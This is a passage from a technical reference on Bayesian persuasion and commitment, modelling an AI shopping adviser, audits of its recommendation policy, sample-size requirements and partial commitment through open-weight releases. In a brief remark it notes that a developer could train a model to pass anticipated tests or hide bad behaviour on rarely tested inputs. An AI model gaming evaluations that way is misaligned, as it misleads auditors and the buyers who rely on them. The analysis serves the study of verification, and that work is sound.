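In a model that Felix Várdy published in 2004, the follower must pay to see the leader's move, though the price can be arbitrarily small. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain why commitment fails in the model's pure equilibria. The follower already predicts the leader's move correctly, so she would learn nothing from seeing it and doesn't pay. The leader knows she won't see his move, so he chooses as he would in the simultaneous game. As with noise, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage if the price is low enough.

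That escape is not always available. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study contests such as two pressure groups spending money to win a favourable law. In their model, each side has exactly one best level of spending for any belief about the other, so the leader never has a reason to randomize. The follower can therefore always work out what he spent without observing it, and any observation cost, however small, removes the value of commitment in every equilibrium. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), also by Morgan and Várdy, extends the result to many standard games, including textbook models of firms competing on quantity or price. When observing the leader has a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower couldn't observe him.

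Commitment remains effective if the follower can pay to see something that she cannot predict. In Morgan and Várdy's example of a long-jump competition, the second jumper can pay to see how far the first one jumped, which depends on luck as well as effort. Even if she predicts the effort perfectly, she cannot predict the distance, so she pays to see it when the cost is small, and the first jumper keeps the full value of moving first.

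Real players do not predict each other perfectly, and *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment regains its value under quantal-response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise an earlier laboratory study by Morgan and Várdy in which leaders kept their advantage when observation was cheap but lost it when observation was expensive.

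### The adviser when reading has a cost

The same reasoning gives a stronger result for the shopping adviser than for Huck and Müller's game. The derivation is this reference's own. Suppose the buyer can learn q by paying an observation cost c > 0. To keep the seller's choice to a single number, consider only policies that recommend every good product. Following the recommendations is then worth 0.3 − 0.7q per product to the buyer, and any product the adviser doesn't recommend is bad.

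Suppose the seller posts q = 3/7, as the buyer expects. Following recommendations and leaving are both worth 0 to her. Reading the file would only confirm what she expected and leave her with −c, so she doesn't read it. Her purchases then cannot depend on what the file contains, so the seller is in the same position as one that chooses q in secret. It would switch to q = 1, buyers would ignore the adviser, and sales would be 0.

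Setting q below 3/7 doesn't give the buyer a reason to read the file. At q = 0.2 the recommendations are worth 0.16 to her, but she gains nothing by reading the file if she already expects q to be 0.2. She would follow the adviser without reading the file, and the seller would again switch to q = 1.

Randomization does not rescue the seller either. Let r be the probability that the buyer reads the file, and b the probability that she follows a recommendation when she hasn't read it. A buyer who has read the file follows recommendations only if q is at most 3/7. Sales are therefore

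- (0.3 + 0.7q) × (r + (1 − r)b) if q is at most 3/7
- (0.3 + 0.7q) × (1 − r)b if q is above 3/7

Within each range, the seller sells more by raising q, as long as anyone is buying. It would therefore choose only 3/7 or 1, or randomize between them. Following recommendations is worth 0 to the buyer at 3/7 and −0.4 at 1. Reading therefore gets her at most −c, whichever file she finds, while leaving gets her 0. So she never reads, and r = 0. If b were positive, the seller would choose q = 1, and the buyer would do better with b = 0. Sales are therefore 0 in every equilibrium, however small c is.

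The mixed equilibrium near the commitment outcome disappears because the shopping seller's best policy gives the seller the whole surplus, leaving the buyer none to protect by reading the policy. In Huck and Müller's game, the follower gains by matching the leader's actual move, so information about that move can be useful to her.

Noise would be less damaging if checking the policy were free. Bagwell's theorem applies only when the follower always has a single best reply, and at q = 3/7 the buyer is indifferent. Suppose a free test tells her whether q exceeds 3/7 and is wrong 1 percent of the time. She loses nothing by refusing to buy whenever the adviser fails the test. The seller then makes sales of 0.594 at q = 3/7 and only 0.01 at q = 1, so it chooses 3/7. This result depends on the buyer acting on the test even though she gains nothing by it, and she wouldn't use the test if it cost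 even a cent.

### Buyers with a reason to read

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think these fragility results are themselves fragile, because they require the follower to have no doubt about what the leader did before she looks. In practice, they argue, she is usually a little unsure of his rationality, preferences or beliefs. Looking therefore has some value to her, so commitment can have value to him.

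The shopping example supports them, up to a point. Suppose one seller in ten is honest on principle and always posts q = 0, buyers can't tell which sellers these are, and reading a file costs 0.01. If nobody read, the other sellers would all post q = 1. A buyer who read would then gain 0.3 from each honest seller and avoid the rest, for an average net gain of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. So some buyers do read. In equilibrium, each buyer reads 40 percent of the time and otherwise follows recommendations unread. A self-interested seller makes sales of 0.6 whether it posts q = 3/7, in which case everyone buys, or q = 1, in which case only the non-readers buy. It posts q = 1 about 3 percent of the time, just often enough to make reading worth its cost. The presence of a few honest sellers therefore restores the full value of commitment to all the others.

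This works only if reading costs less than 0.03, or 3 percent of the buyer's gain from a good product. Learning q from billions of parameters would cost someone buying a kettle far more than that. A company that makes a million purchases through one adviser could spread the cost across them and might find it worthwhile.

A buyer could also bind herself to read the policy. The purchasing agent in the earlier discussion of program equilibrium buys only if it can verify that q is at most 0.2. If the agent cannot skip this check, the seller's best response is q = 0.2, and the buyer gains 0.16 − c per product. The rule has to be binding because once the buyer trusts the seller to post 0.2, she would rather skip the check and save its cost, c.

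### Persuasion when the receiver does not see the policy

Several papers drop the assumption that the receiver sees the sender's whole policy, and their results are less pessimistic. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender gathers information privately, and the receiver sees only what the sender discloses about the number, design and results of its experiments. The sender can still achieve the full-commitment payoff in equilibrium if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" action that the sender never prefers to the actions it hopes to induce. In the shopping example, refusing to buy is such an action. A seller that could disclose a test of each product, with a design and result the buyer could check, might therefore reach 0.6 without committing in advance, but a chatbot that says "Buy" has disclosed no such test.

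*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that a sender with limited commitment gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium unless that payoff exceeds the payoff from full disclosure and the receiver is unsure whether the sender can run additional experiments. The shopping seller meets the first condition because it gets 0.6 with commitment and 0.3 with full disclosure. If the buyer also wonders what other tests the seller ran and didn't disclose, the seller could lose part of the difference.

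*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) models persuasion as a process that takes time and requires effort from both sender and listener at every moment, with neither able to commit to continuing. When the effort required is small enough, the possible outcomes range from approximately the sender's best policy to approximately full revelation. The listener in this model spends her effort processing evidence about the state, which is useful to her in itself. Reading an adviser's weights also takes effort, but it shows the reader how the adviser reports, which is useful only if she can't already predict it.

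### Senders who lose nothing when their policy goes unread

Some senders don't need anyone to read their policy. In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2025) study settings with finitely many states and actions. They prove that, for all but a negligible set of preferences, commitment has no value exactly when a sender who can commit has an optimal policy that is deterministic ("partitional" in their terms), meaning it always sends the same message in a given state. When such a policy exists, the sender can do equally well with cheap talk.

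Suppose a deterministic policy is optimal, but in some state the sender would prefer the action that a different message produces. The sender could then send that other message in that state with a tiny probability. The receiver almost always has a strict preference about what to do after each message, so this small change would not alter her response. The sender would gain, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal. The sender therefore has no reason to depart from the policy in any state, even when nobody is watching.

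For example, a seller that has to take back bad products wants to follow its best policy whether or not anyone reads the file. If it earns 1 on a good sale but loses 0.2 on a bad one after refunds and shipping, that policy is q = 0. The original seller's best policy, q = 3/7, requires randomization, and the seller loses all its sales if nobody reads the policy.

Kamenica and Lin also calculate how common these cases are. When the receiver has two actions, such as buying and not buying, commitment has no value for at least a quarter of all possible preferences, and the share approaches a quarter as the number of states grows. With three actions, the corresponding figure is 1 in 27. The calculation weights all preferences equally, so it is weak evidence about retailers, many of whom earn money on every sale.

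An adviser running at temperature 0 can still need commitment, even though its output is deterministic. A seller restricted to deterministic policies would choose full honesty and sell 0.3 if it could commit, but would still sell 0 if it could not. Kamenica and Lin call a school's grading fair if students with the same relevant attributes get the same grade, and show that a school that values commitment must prefer to grade unfairly. An adviser at temperature 0 that reaches q = 3/7 through the wording of listings is unfair in the same sense, and its seller still depends on buyers knowing the policy.

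### One reader for every buyer

The result of zero sales assumes that each buyer decides for herself whether to read. Suppose instead that an auditor reads the policy, regardless of what buyers would pay for it, and publishes q. Buyers then see q for free, so the seller's choice affects what they do, and its best policy is again q = 3/7, with sales of 0.6. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the general point that commitment can keep its value when the follower is bound to observe the leader, even if the information is worth nothing to her. In their two-action example, the leader gets his full commitment payoff once the follower sees his move with a probability of at least 3/4. In the experiments in *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002), leaders likewise gained more when followers were more likely to see their move, although they did not exploit the advantage fully.

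The auditor needs to reach only some of the buyers. Suppose a share a of buyers see the published figure and the rest follow recommendations without seeing it. The seller makes sales of 0.6 if it posts q = 3/7, and 1 − a if it posts q = 1 and loses the informed buyers, so it keeps to 3/7 as long as a is at least 0.4. The uninformed buyers, who can be up to 60 percent of the total, can then safely follow the adviser, because raising q would drive away the informed buyers and not increase the seller's total sales.

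Buyers would not pay for an audit, even collectively, because they gain nothing at q = 3/7. The seller would, since it sells nothing without one. But buyers then have to trust that an auditor paid by the seller has read the file, and the auditor could save money by certifying 3/7 without reading it. A regulator with a legal duty to read the file, or a competitor hoping to expose a bad policy, has a reason to read it whether or not buyers gain. The auditor also doesn't have to interpret the parameters if running the adviser on products of known quality gives a good enough estimate of q.

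## The view that measured behaviour can stand in for reading

A buyer can apply Bayes' rule without knowing how an adviser works. The rule requires only μ(ω)π(m|ω), the joint probability of a state and a message, which anyone can estimate by counting how often the two occur together. If half of the products an adviser recommends turn out to be good, the buyer's posterior that a recommended product is good is 0.5, whether the adviser is a language model or a salesman choosing at random. On this view, nobody has to interpret the weights, because a long enough record of what the adviser said about products of known quality reveals its policy.

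How long the record must be depends on the policy, and the policy that the seller would most like to use needs the longest.

### Learning a policy by counting

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* studies a receiver who learns in this way. The sender fixes one policy and keeps to it. In each round the receiver sees a message, acts on her current estimate of what it means, and then sees the true state. Her estimated posterior for a state after message m is the number of past rounds with that state and that message, divided by the number of past rounds with that message. (The model gives her one example of each message before the first round, so she never divides by zero.)

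If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round k, relative to persuading a receiver who knows the policy, is at most

Σ √(p(m)/k) × ν(m)/d(m), where the sum runs over all messages m.

- p(m) is the overall probability of message m.
- ν(m) measures how uncertain the receiver should be after m. It is the square root of Σ y(1 − y), where y runs over the posterior probabilities of the states, and it is 0 if the message settles the matter.
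- d(m) is the distance from the true posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between two actions.

The receiver takes the wrong action only if her estimate crosses one of these decision boundaries, which requires an error of at least d(m). By Markov's inequality, the chance of an error that large is at most her average error divided by d(m). After h sightings of a message, her average error is at most ν(m)/√h, and a message with probability p(m) turns up about p(m) × k times. Weighting the chance of a mistake on each message by that message's probability, then summing over messages, proves the bound.

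For the shopping adviser at q = 0.35, "Skip" adds nothing to the sum, because it always means that the product is bad. "Buy" has probability 0.545 and leaves a posterior of 0.55, so the bound is about 7.3/√k. This is very cautious, as it guarantees a loss below 0.05 only after about 21,000 rounds. The bound is more useful for showing what makes a policy hard to learn. As q approaches 3/7, d(m) for "Buy" shrinks to 0 and the bound grows without limit. Extra messages also raise the bound, which grows with the square root of their number if all messages are equally likely and equally close to a boundary.

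The earlier paper *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a random mix of actions and sends no messages. The follower infers the mix from the leader's past actions, and the paper bounds the leader's loss in terms of the number of interactions and the randomness of the mix. A sender's policy in a persuasion game is harder to learn because the receiver needs a separate posterior for every message.

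*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* uses a game with n equally likely states to show how many rounds a receiver may need to learn a sender's policy from observation. The receiver takes action i only if state i is the most likely and every other state has a probability of at least 1/(2(n − 1)). The sender earns 1 when the receiver's action matches the state, and 0 otherwise. The sender's best policy uses n equally frequent messages. Each message gives one state probability 1/2 and every other state the minimum, so every posterior lies on a decision boundary. If the sender uses a policy within ε of the best, the receiver needs at least on the order of n/(ε²(ε + 1/n)) rounds before the sender's payoff comes within ε of the maximum. At ε = 1/n, this is on the order of n⁴. In the matching Stackelberg game, on the order of n³ log n observations are enough, because each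 one informs the follower about the single distribution she has to learn. These growth rates omit constants and apply to one family of games, so they don't give a sample size for a real adviser.

The paper's remedy is to design the policy for a receiver who is still learning it. In one example, a planner warns visitors away from incidents in a city with 40 locations and 20 possible incidents. If visitors already know the policy, the best one gets its value from four different alerts. A policy optimised for visitors with 100 rounds of experience relies on two, and makes the best response to an alert stand out more clearly from the second best.

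### The sample-size calculation

Suppose an auditor tests the adviser on n bad products, and buyers follow it only if it recommended at most 3/7 of them. If the true q is exactly 3/7, the measured share exceeds 3/7 about half the time, and a larger n doesn't help. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) proves an equivalent result for a receiver who sees only a sample of past states and messages. Under the policy that is best for the sender in the standard theory, the chance that the receiver finds a recommendation credible tends to one half as the sample grows.

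The seller can lower q to leave room for error. To work out how far, assume that

- the auditor draws the test products independently and at random from the bad products that buyers will meet
- the quality labels are correct
- the adviser's policy doesn't change, and it recommends every good product
- everyone knows that 30 percent of products are good.

The measured share then has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n) and is roughly normal. Its chance of exceeding 3/7 is 5 percent when

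n = 1.645² × q(1 − q) / (3/7 − q)².

At q = 0.41 this is 2.706 × 0.2419 / 0.0186², or about 1,900. At q = 0.35 it is 2.706 × 0.2275 / 0.0786², or about 100.

| q | Sales if buyers follow the adviser | Buyer's expected gain | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.090 | 35 |
| 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.055 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 800 |
| 0.41 | 0.587 | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| 0.42 | 0.594 | 0.006 | 9,000 |
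| 3/7 | 0.600 | 0 | no number is enough |

Using exact binomial probabilities changes the smaller figures by a few tests. The seller must trade off persuading buyers against letting them verify the policy, and each further increase in sales takes more tests than the last. Halving the gap between its sales and 0.6 takes about four times as many tests, and narrowing it to 0.001 would take more than 300,000.

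The 5 percent in this calculation limits the seller's risk of failing through bad luck. Buyers are less protected, because an adviser with q = 0.5, which would cost them 0.05 per product, passes a 100-test audit about 7 percent of the time. A stricter auditor could set the pass mark low enough that any adviser with q of 3/7 or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. For the seller to still pass 95 percent of the time, the audit would then need about 7,600 tests if the adviser's q is 0.41 and about 410 if it is 0.35.

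A buyer who only counts past recommendations has a harder task than the auditor. She estimates what share of them were good without using the known 30 percent. She needs about 5,500 recommendations at q = 0.41, and 260 at q = 0.35, to have a 95 percent chance of finding that share above one half.

The assumption about which products the auditor draws is easy to overlook. Suppose half the bad products are clothes and half are electronics, and the adviser recommends 62 percent of the bad clothes and 20 percent of the bad electronics. The overall q is 0.41, so the adviser passes, but someone who buys only clothes faces a q of 0.62. If 30 percent of clothes are good, the probability that a recommended item of clothing is good is 0.41, and she shouldn't buy it.

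### How a seller responds to a short record

A seller that knows how long the record will be can choose q to balance more recommendations against the risk of failing. The table gives the seller's best q if buyers follow the adviser only when the measured share is at most 3/7. The sales and gains figures account for the chance of failing.

| Tests on bad products | Seller's best q | Sales | Buyer's expected gain |
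|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.065 |
| 1,900 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Buyers know q exactly | 3/7 | 0.60 | 0 |

Buyers do far better with two tests than with 1,900, because one recommended bad product is then enough to fail the adviser, so the seller rarely risks recommending any. Sood and Best prove a general version of this result for the prosecutor and judge, showing that some finite sample size gives the lowest rate of false recommendations. The receiver would prefer more data if the sender's policy were fixed, but more data also lets the sender choose a policy that is worse for the receiver.

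A short record doesn't always help. Sood and Best find that when there are many states and few observations, a sender may use the same message for a rare state and a more common one, even if the sender and receiver want the same thing. The receiver then loses detail that the sender would have been happy to give.

These results depend on buyers taking the record at face value. A buyer who worked out that a seller facing 100 tests chooses q = 0.33 would attribute a failed audit to bad luck and follow the adviser anyway. The seller could then raise q to 1 without losing her, as in Bagwell's game. Sood and Best exclude this by assuming that receivers estimate frequencies from data and don't reason about the sender's incentives. In practice, a purchasing agent with a fixed pass mark would also prevent it.

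### Buyers who learn only from what they buy

An auditor sees the quality of every test product, but a shopper usually learns the quality of only the products she buys. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, models this case with a seller and buyers, using the same numbers as the shopping adviser example. The seller announces q = 3/7 and keeps to it. Buyers start out believing the announcement but suspect that the seller might be recommending 60 percent of products regardless of quality, which would make the recommendations worthless.

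A good purchase has probability 0.30 under the announced policy and 0.18 under the suspicion, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the suspicion by 0.6. A bad purchase has respective probabilities of 0.30 and 0.42, so it multiplies the odds by 1.4. If the odds ever exceed some threshold, buyers stop following the adviser. They then buy nothing, so they learn nothing more about quality and never regain their trust, even though the announcement was true.

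With a threshold below 1.4, one bad purchase at the start is enough to make a buyer switch, and half of all first purchases are bad. Expected sales therefore end up below the 0.3 per product that a fully honest adviser sells. An honest adviser never gives its buyers a bad purchase, so they have no reason to switch, and Ko shows that a patient enough seller prefers full honesty in such cases. How quickly real buyers lose trust is an open question, and with a high threshold the original policy can still do better than full honesty.

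Buyers can lose trust permanently here only because they stop getting evidence when they stop buying. Ko finds that receivers eventually identify the true policy if they learn the state regardless of what they do. A public record of tests would have the same effect because it keeps growing whether or not anyone buys.

### Records that constrain a sender who is free to change

In all these models, the sender has already fixed its policy and the record only reveals it. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that a record can sometimes fix the policy too. The sender announces a probability for each state in every period and can change its method whenever it likes. The receiver checks whether the forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 70 percent chance have happened about 70 percent of the time. She takes the forecasts at face value as long as the sender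 passes this test, and the sender incurs a penalty while it fails.

If the process that generates the states is stable over time and the penalty is large enough, the sender's best long-run payoff equals what it would get in Bayesian persuasion with commitment. Calibration requires the forecasts to be right on average, but the sender can still withhold some of what it knows. For example, if the chance of rain is always either 80 or 20 percent, a forecaster can pass the calibration test by announcing 60 and 40 percent and mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions, but would fail by announcing 100 and 0 percent.

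In the shop example, the adviser would say "50 percent likely to be good" about every good product and three in seven bad ones, and "0 percent" about the rest. These statements are perfectly calibrated and produce the same 0.6 in sales. The weak point is the penalty. The theorem covers penalties above (1 + √2) times a measure of the sender's largest payoff, which here means a fine worth more than about 3.4 sales for every period in which the adviser fails. A buyer who only walks away imposes no fine. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that ordinary shoppers could hold a seller to its policy by checking its record.

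Passing a calibration test is also weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process being forecast can still produce calibrated forecasts, and Jain and Perchet build on that result.

### Certified samples

Zhang and Li describe the most complete procedure for replacing inspection with measurement. In their model, a platform chooses some of its messages freely, and users never learn which ones. Before the platform opens, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of N recommendations, each paired with the true state. Zhang and Li call this stage calibration, though it involves no forecasts.

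The sample shows how often each recommendation accompanies each state, averaged over the platform's internal workings. Zhang and Li prove that the user's posterior and best action depend on the mechanism only through this joint distribution. An adviser that always follows a policy with q = 0.4 is the same to her as one that follows a policy with q = 1/3 nine times in ten and otherwise recommends everything. No such sample, however large, can distinguish two mechanisms with identical distributions, but she can choose her best action without knowing which one she faces.

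A test then decides whether the platform may open:

1. Everyone starts with a finite list of possible platforms and a prior probability for each.
2. Bayes' rule updates those probabilities from the certified sample.
3. Averaging over the updated list gives a predicted joint distribution of states and recommendations.
4. The platform opens only if, under that prediction, following each possible recommendation beats every alternative action by at least a chosen margin. Otherwise users decide without it.

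Suppose the adviser's q is either 0.35 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, and the margin is 0. The average q has to be at most 3/7, so the sample must raise the probability that q is 0.35 to about 83 percent. One bad product that the adviser doesn't recommend raises it to 76 percent, and a second raises it to 91 percent. Two tests are enough here, compared with the 100 calculated earlier, because the buyer already knows that q is one of two widely spaced values, which a real buyer doesn't know.

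Zhang and Li also give a guarantee that needs no list. For a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula requires about 17,500 records at q = 0.35 and 400,000 at q = 0.41. Like the bound for the learning receiver, it covers the worst case and greatly overstates the number this simple example needs. Requiring a margin for buyers reduces sales more modestly. If buyers must gain at least γ on average from each recommended product, the seller can sell at most 0.6/(1 + γ), so a margin of 0.1 lowers maximum sales from 0.6 to 0.545.

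Their main theorem says that once a sample passes, following every recommendation is an exact equilibrium, in which users can't gain by ignoring the platform and the platform can't gain by sending something else when it is free to choose. A further theorem says that a platform whose recommendations are strictly worth following will pass with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, provided that all the candidates on the list use the same set of recommendations. Without that condition, a bad candidate might use a message that the true platform never sends. The sample can make this candidate very unlikely but may never rule it out, so the test keeps failing because of a message no one will receive. Neither theorem shows that a seller would choose to install a good policy, since the model takes the policy as given.

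### Which assumptions an open-weight release supplies

The procedure depends on authentic records, a sender who cannot influence the sample, and a platform that behaves the same way in use as it did in calibration.

Each test record pairs the adviser's message with the product's true quality, and a release lets outsiders verify the message. Anyone who downloads the adviser can generate its messages and repeat the run, so no one has to trust a single certifier to report them. The product's true quality still has to come from returns, laboratory tests or expert reviewers, and small errors in those sources can change the result when q is near the boundary. If 4 percent of the "bad" test products are actually good, an adviser with q = 0.41 will appear to have a q of 0.43 and fail, and running more tests with the same error rate won't correct the estimate.

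Access to the weights can also reduce the number of listings a tester needs. For a one-word answer, the tester can read the probability of "Buy" from the model's output instead of sampling a single reply. This removes the randomness of sampling and leaves only the variation between listings. If those probabilities average 0.41 across bad listings with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 80 listings give the same precision as 1,900 listings with one sampled reply each. At temperature 0 the tester needs just as many listings as before, because each probability is either 0 or 1.

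The seller has some influence over the sample. It can't delete unfavourable results from a stranger's computer, or change a file that is already public to suit products the tester picks afterwards. But the seller trained the model before releasing it, and a developer who can guess what the tests will look like can train for them, or leave bad behaviour on inputs too rare for testers to try. In Zhang and Li's model, by contrast, the sender makes no choice that affects the sample.

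A release gives the least support to the remaining assumption, that the adviser the tester measures behaves like the one the buyer uses. The tester's estimate of q holds only for the prompt, settings and products she used. Even if she copies the seller's choices exactly, she has measured the adviser on her own machine, while the buyer gets a recommendation from the seller's website.

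## The view that a release does not bind the system people talk to

On this view, a release can make a policy fixed and known but not binding, because whoever generates the messages can still generate them some other way. For example, a buyer who reads "Buy" on the seller's website can't tell how the seller produced that message. The seller may have run the released model once, under the published settings, and shown her the result. It may instead have run a different model, or run the released one several times and kept the answer it preferred.

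Hasani Balyani and colleagues hold a version of this view. They treat language-model advisers as cheap talk because the advice comes after the state is known and no outsider verifies the policy behind it. The timing does not rule out commitment, since the message in Bayesian persuasion also comes after the state. The theory requires only that nobody chooses the policy after seeing the state, and a fixed set of weights meets that requirement because the same weights process every product. The lack of outside verification is the more serious problem, because the company running the weights can still decide, product by product, whether to use their output.

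### What models do when nothing binds them

The experiment used Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the state by a bias b. It covered eight models, five levels of bias, five prompts and 200 states per condition, for a total of 39,569 calls.

In the cheap-talk equilibrium, the sender can credibly name only an interval that contains the state. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the sender's bias, so at b = 0.12 the sender can only say whether the state is below or above 0.26. The models' reports revealed far more, because they mostly gave the state plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

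This openness also benefited the models, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and could correct for the bias. Announcing the state plus 0.12 gave the model an average loss of 0.0144 per message, whereas announcing the two equilibrium intervals would have given it a loss of 0.0496. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models often named a correct interval, but this hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 conditions across all eight models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not show what the models would do where they would benefit from being vague.

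The shopping seller does earn more by being vague. It gets 0.6 by mixing bad products with good ones and 0.3 by separating them. Two of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Kimi-K3, have published weights, but the experiment also leaves out the party this view is most concerned with, someone between the model and its receiver who has a reason to change the message. For example, an honest model doesn't protect a buyer if the seller can discard its answers.

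### A policy that binds some of the time

The seller might serve the released model to most visitors and something else to the rest. Economists describe this with a binding probability ρ, the probability that the message comes from the announced policy. Otherwise, the sender chooses the message after seeing the state. The receiver sees the message but not how it was chosen. Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, and Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse models of this kind.

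A shopping seller that is free to choose recommends every product. If the released policy recommends a share q of bad products, and the website follows that policy with probability ρ and otherwise lets the seller choose, the website recommends ρq + (1 − ρ) of bad products on average. With q = 3/7 and ρ = 0.8, that is 54 percent. The probability that a recommended product is good is then 0.44, and a buyer who knows ρ leaves.

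The seller can win her back by releasing a stricter model. Buyers follow recommendations as long as the website recommends at most 3/7 of bad products, so the released q can be at most

q = 1 − 4/(7ρ).

| ρ | Highest released q that buyers accept | Share of bad products the website recommends | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
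| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | none | at least 0.50 | 0 |

At ρ = 4/7 the released model has to be fully honest. Below that, even a fully honest model can't make up for the seller's own recommendations, and sales fall from 0.6 to 0. The threshold follows from Zhang and Li's proof that, in any state, messages the sender wouldn't choose freely can make up at most a share ρ of the total, because only the binding policy can send them. "Skip" is such a message, since a free seller never says it. Buyers follow the website only if it says "Skip" about at least 4/7 of bad products, so ρ must be at least 4/7.

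Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops of this kind are common. Whenever a sender can gain from persuasion, there is some prior and some level of ρ at which a slight fall in ρ causes a large fall in the sender's payoff. They also show that the drop rarely occurs at ρ = 1, so a small doubt about the sender usually does little harm. But that result assumes the sender accounts for the doubt when it chooses its announced policy. A seller that has already released a model with q = 3/7 loses every sale if buyers think ρ is even slightly below 1.

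ρ can also be the share of sellers that serve what they release, so buyers don't have to believe that any one seller switches back and forth. Suppose 80 percent of shopping sites faithfully run a released model with q = 2/7, the rest claim to run it but recommend everything, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers then follow every recommendation. The faithful sites sell half of their products and the others sell all of theirs, which averages to 0.6. Because the other sites recommend everything, the faithful sites have to keep q below 3/7. These sellers know from the start which kind they are, but Lipnowski and colleagues show that this doesn't change the payoffs the sender can reach.

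In the shopping example, the buyer gains nothing at any ρ because the seller always adjusts its model to leave her indifferent. But a receiver with more than two options can benefit from a weaker commitment. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest 0, 1 or 2 units. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, 0 if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise.

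If the report always binds, the leader commissions one that leaves the firm either 75 or 25 percent sure of a good economy. Average investment is 1.5, and the firm earns 0.25, the same as with no report. If the report binds only two thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing one to keep good news believable. Average investment falls to 1.33, and the firm's profit rises to 0.33. When ρ, the probability that the report binds, is below two thirds, the leader cannot raise average investment above 1, the amount the firm would invest without a report.

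Partial commitment can help both sides when their interests partly agree. In the setting Hasani Balyani and colleagues used, Min finds that however large the bias is, sender and receiver can both do better under partial commitment than under cheap talk, and better still under full commitment. An adviser with a modest bias could therefore gain from a release that binds only occasionally, whereas the shopping seller gains nothing from a release until ρ reaches 4/7.

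### Laboratory tests of partial commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had 384 undergraduates play a game with the same structure. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. Each round went as follows:

1. The sender set the probability of each message ("red", "blue" or no message) for each colour, and the receiver saw these settings.
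2. The sender learned the colour and could privately change the settings for it.
3. The computer drew the message from the original settings with probability ρ, and otherwise from the revised ones.
4. The receiver guessed the colour.

The researchers set ρ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1 for different groups. In their general formula, commitment starts to matter at

ρ = (t − μ) / (t(1 − μ)),

where μ is the prior probability of the state that favours the sender and t is the posterior at which the receiver does what the sender wants. For the shopping adviser this is 0.2/0.35, or 4/7. For the urn it is 1/2.

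Half of the groups could send any message, while the other half could withhold the colour but not misstate it. Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess an ideal Bayesian receiver would make.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
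| Senders can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, their messages carried no information at ρ = 0.2 but much more at 0.8, as predicted. At ρ = 0.8, the settings that receivers saw would have produced a correlation of 0.43 on their own. The private revisions alone would have produced 0.02, because senders who learned that the ball was blue often switched from "blue" to "red".

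Receivers seemed to expect this. Fréchette and colleagues calculated how likely red was after a "red" message, assuming the message came from the displayed settings. When ρ, the chance that it did, was 1, receivers guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if that likelihood was above one half than if it was below. When ρ was 0.2, the difference was 6 points. People can therefore discount an announced policy that probably didn't produce the message. But the experimenters told receivers ρ, and shopping sites don't disclose it. The experiment also had no group with ρ between 0.2 and 0.8, so it doesn't show whether behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold.

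Senders conveyed less than the theory predicts even at ρ = 1. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose settings as if they had no commitment power. The receivers didn't all switch their guess at exactly one half, and Fréchette and colleagues calculated that the most profitable settings for senders facing them were more informative than the theoretical optimum. A seller facing real buyers would likewise do better with q somewhat below 3/7.

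Senders who could withhold information but not lie conveyed more of it when commitment was weaker (a lower ρ). Receivers have reason to read silence as bad news, so a sender with good news reveals it when free to choose. An adviser restricted to evidence that buyers can check, such as a laboratory certificate, might therefore serve them well without committing to a reporting policy.

### Drawing twice and showing the better answer

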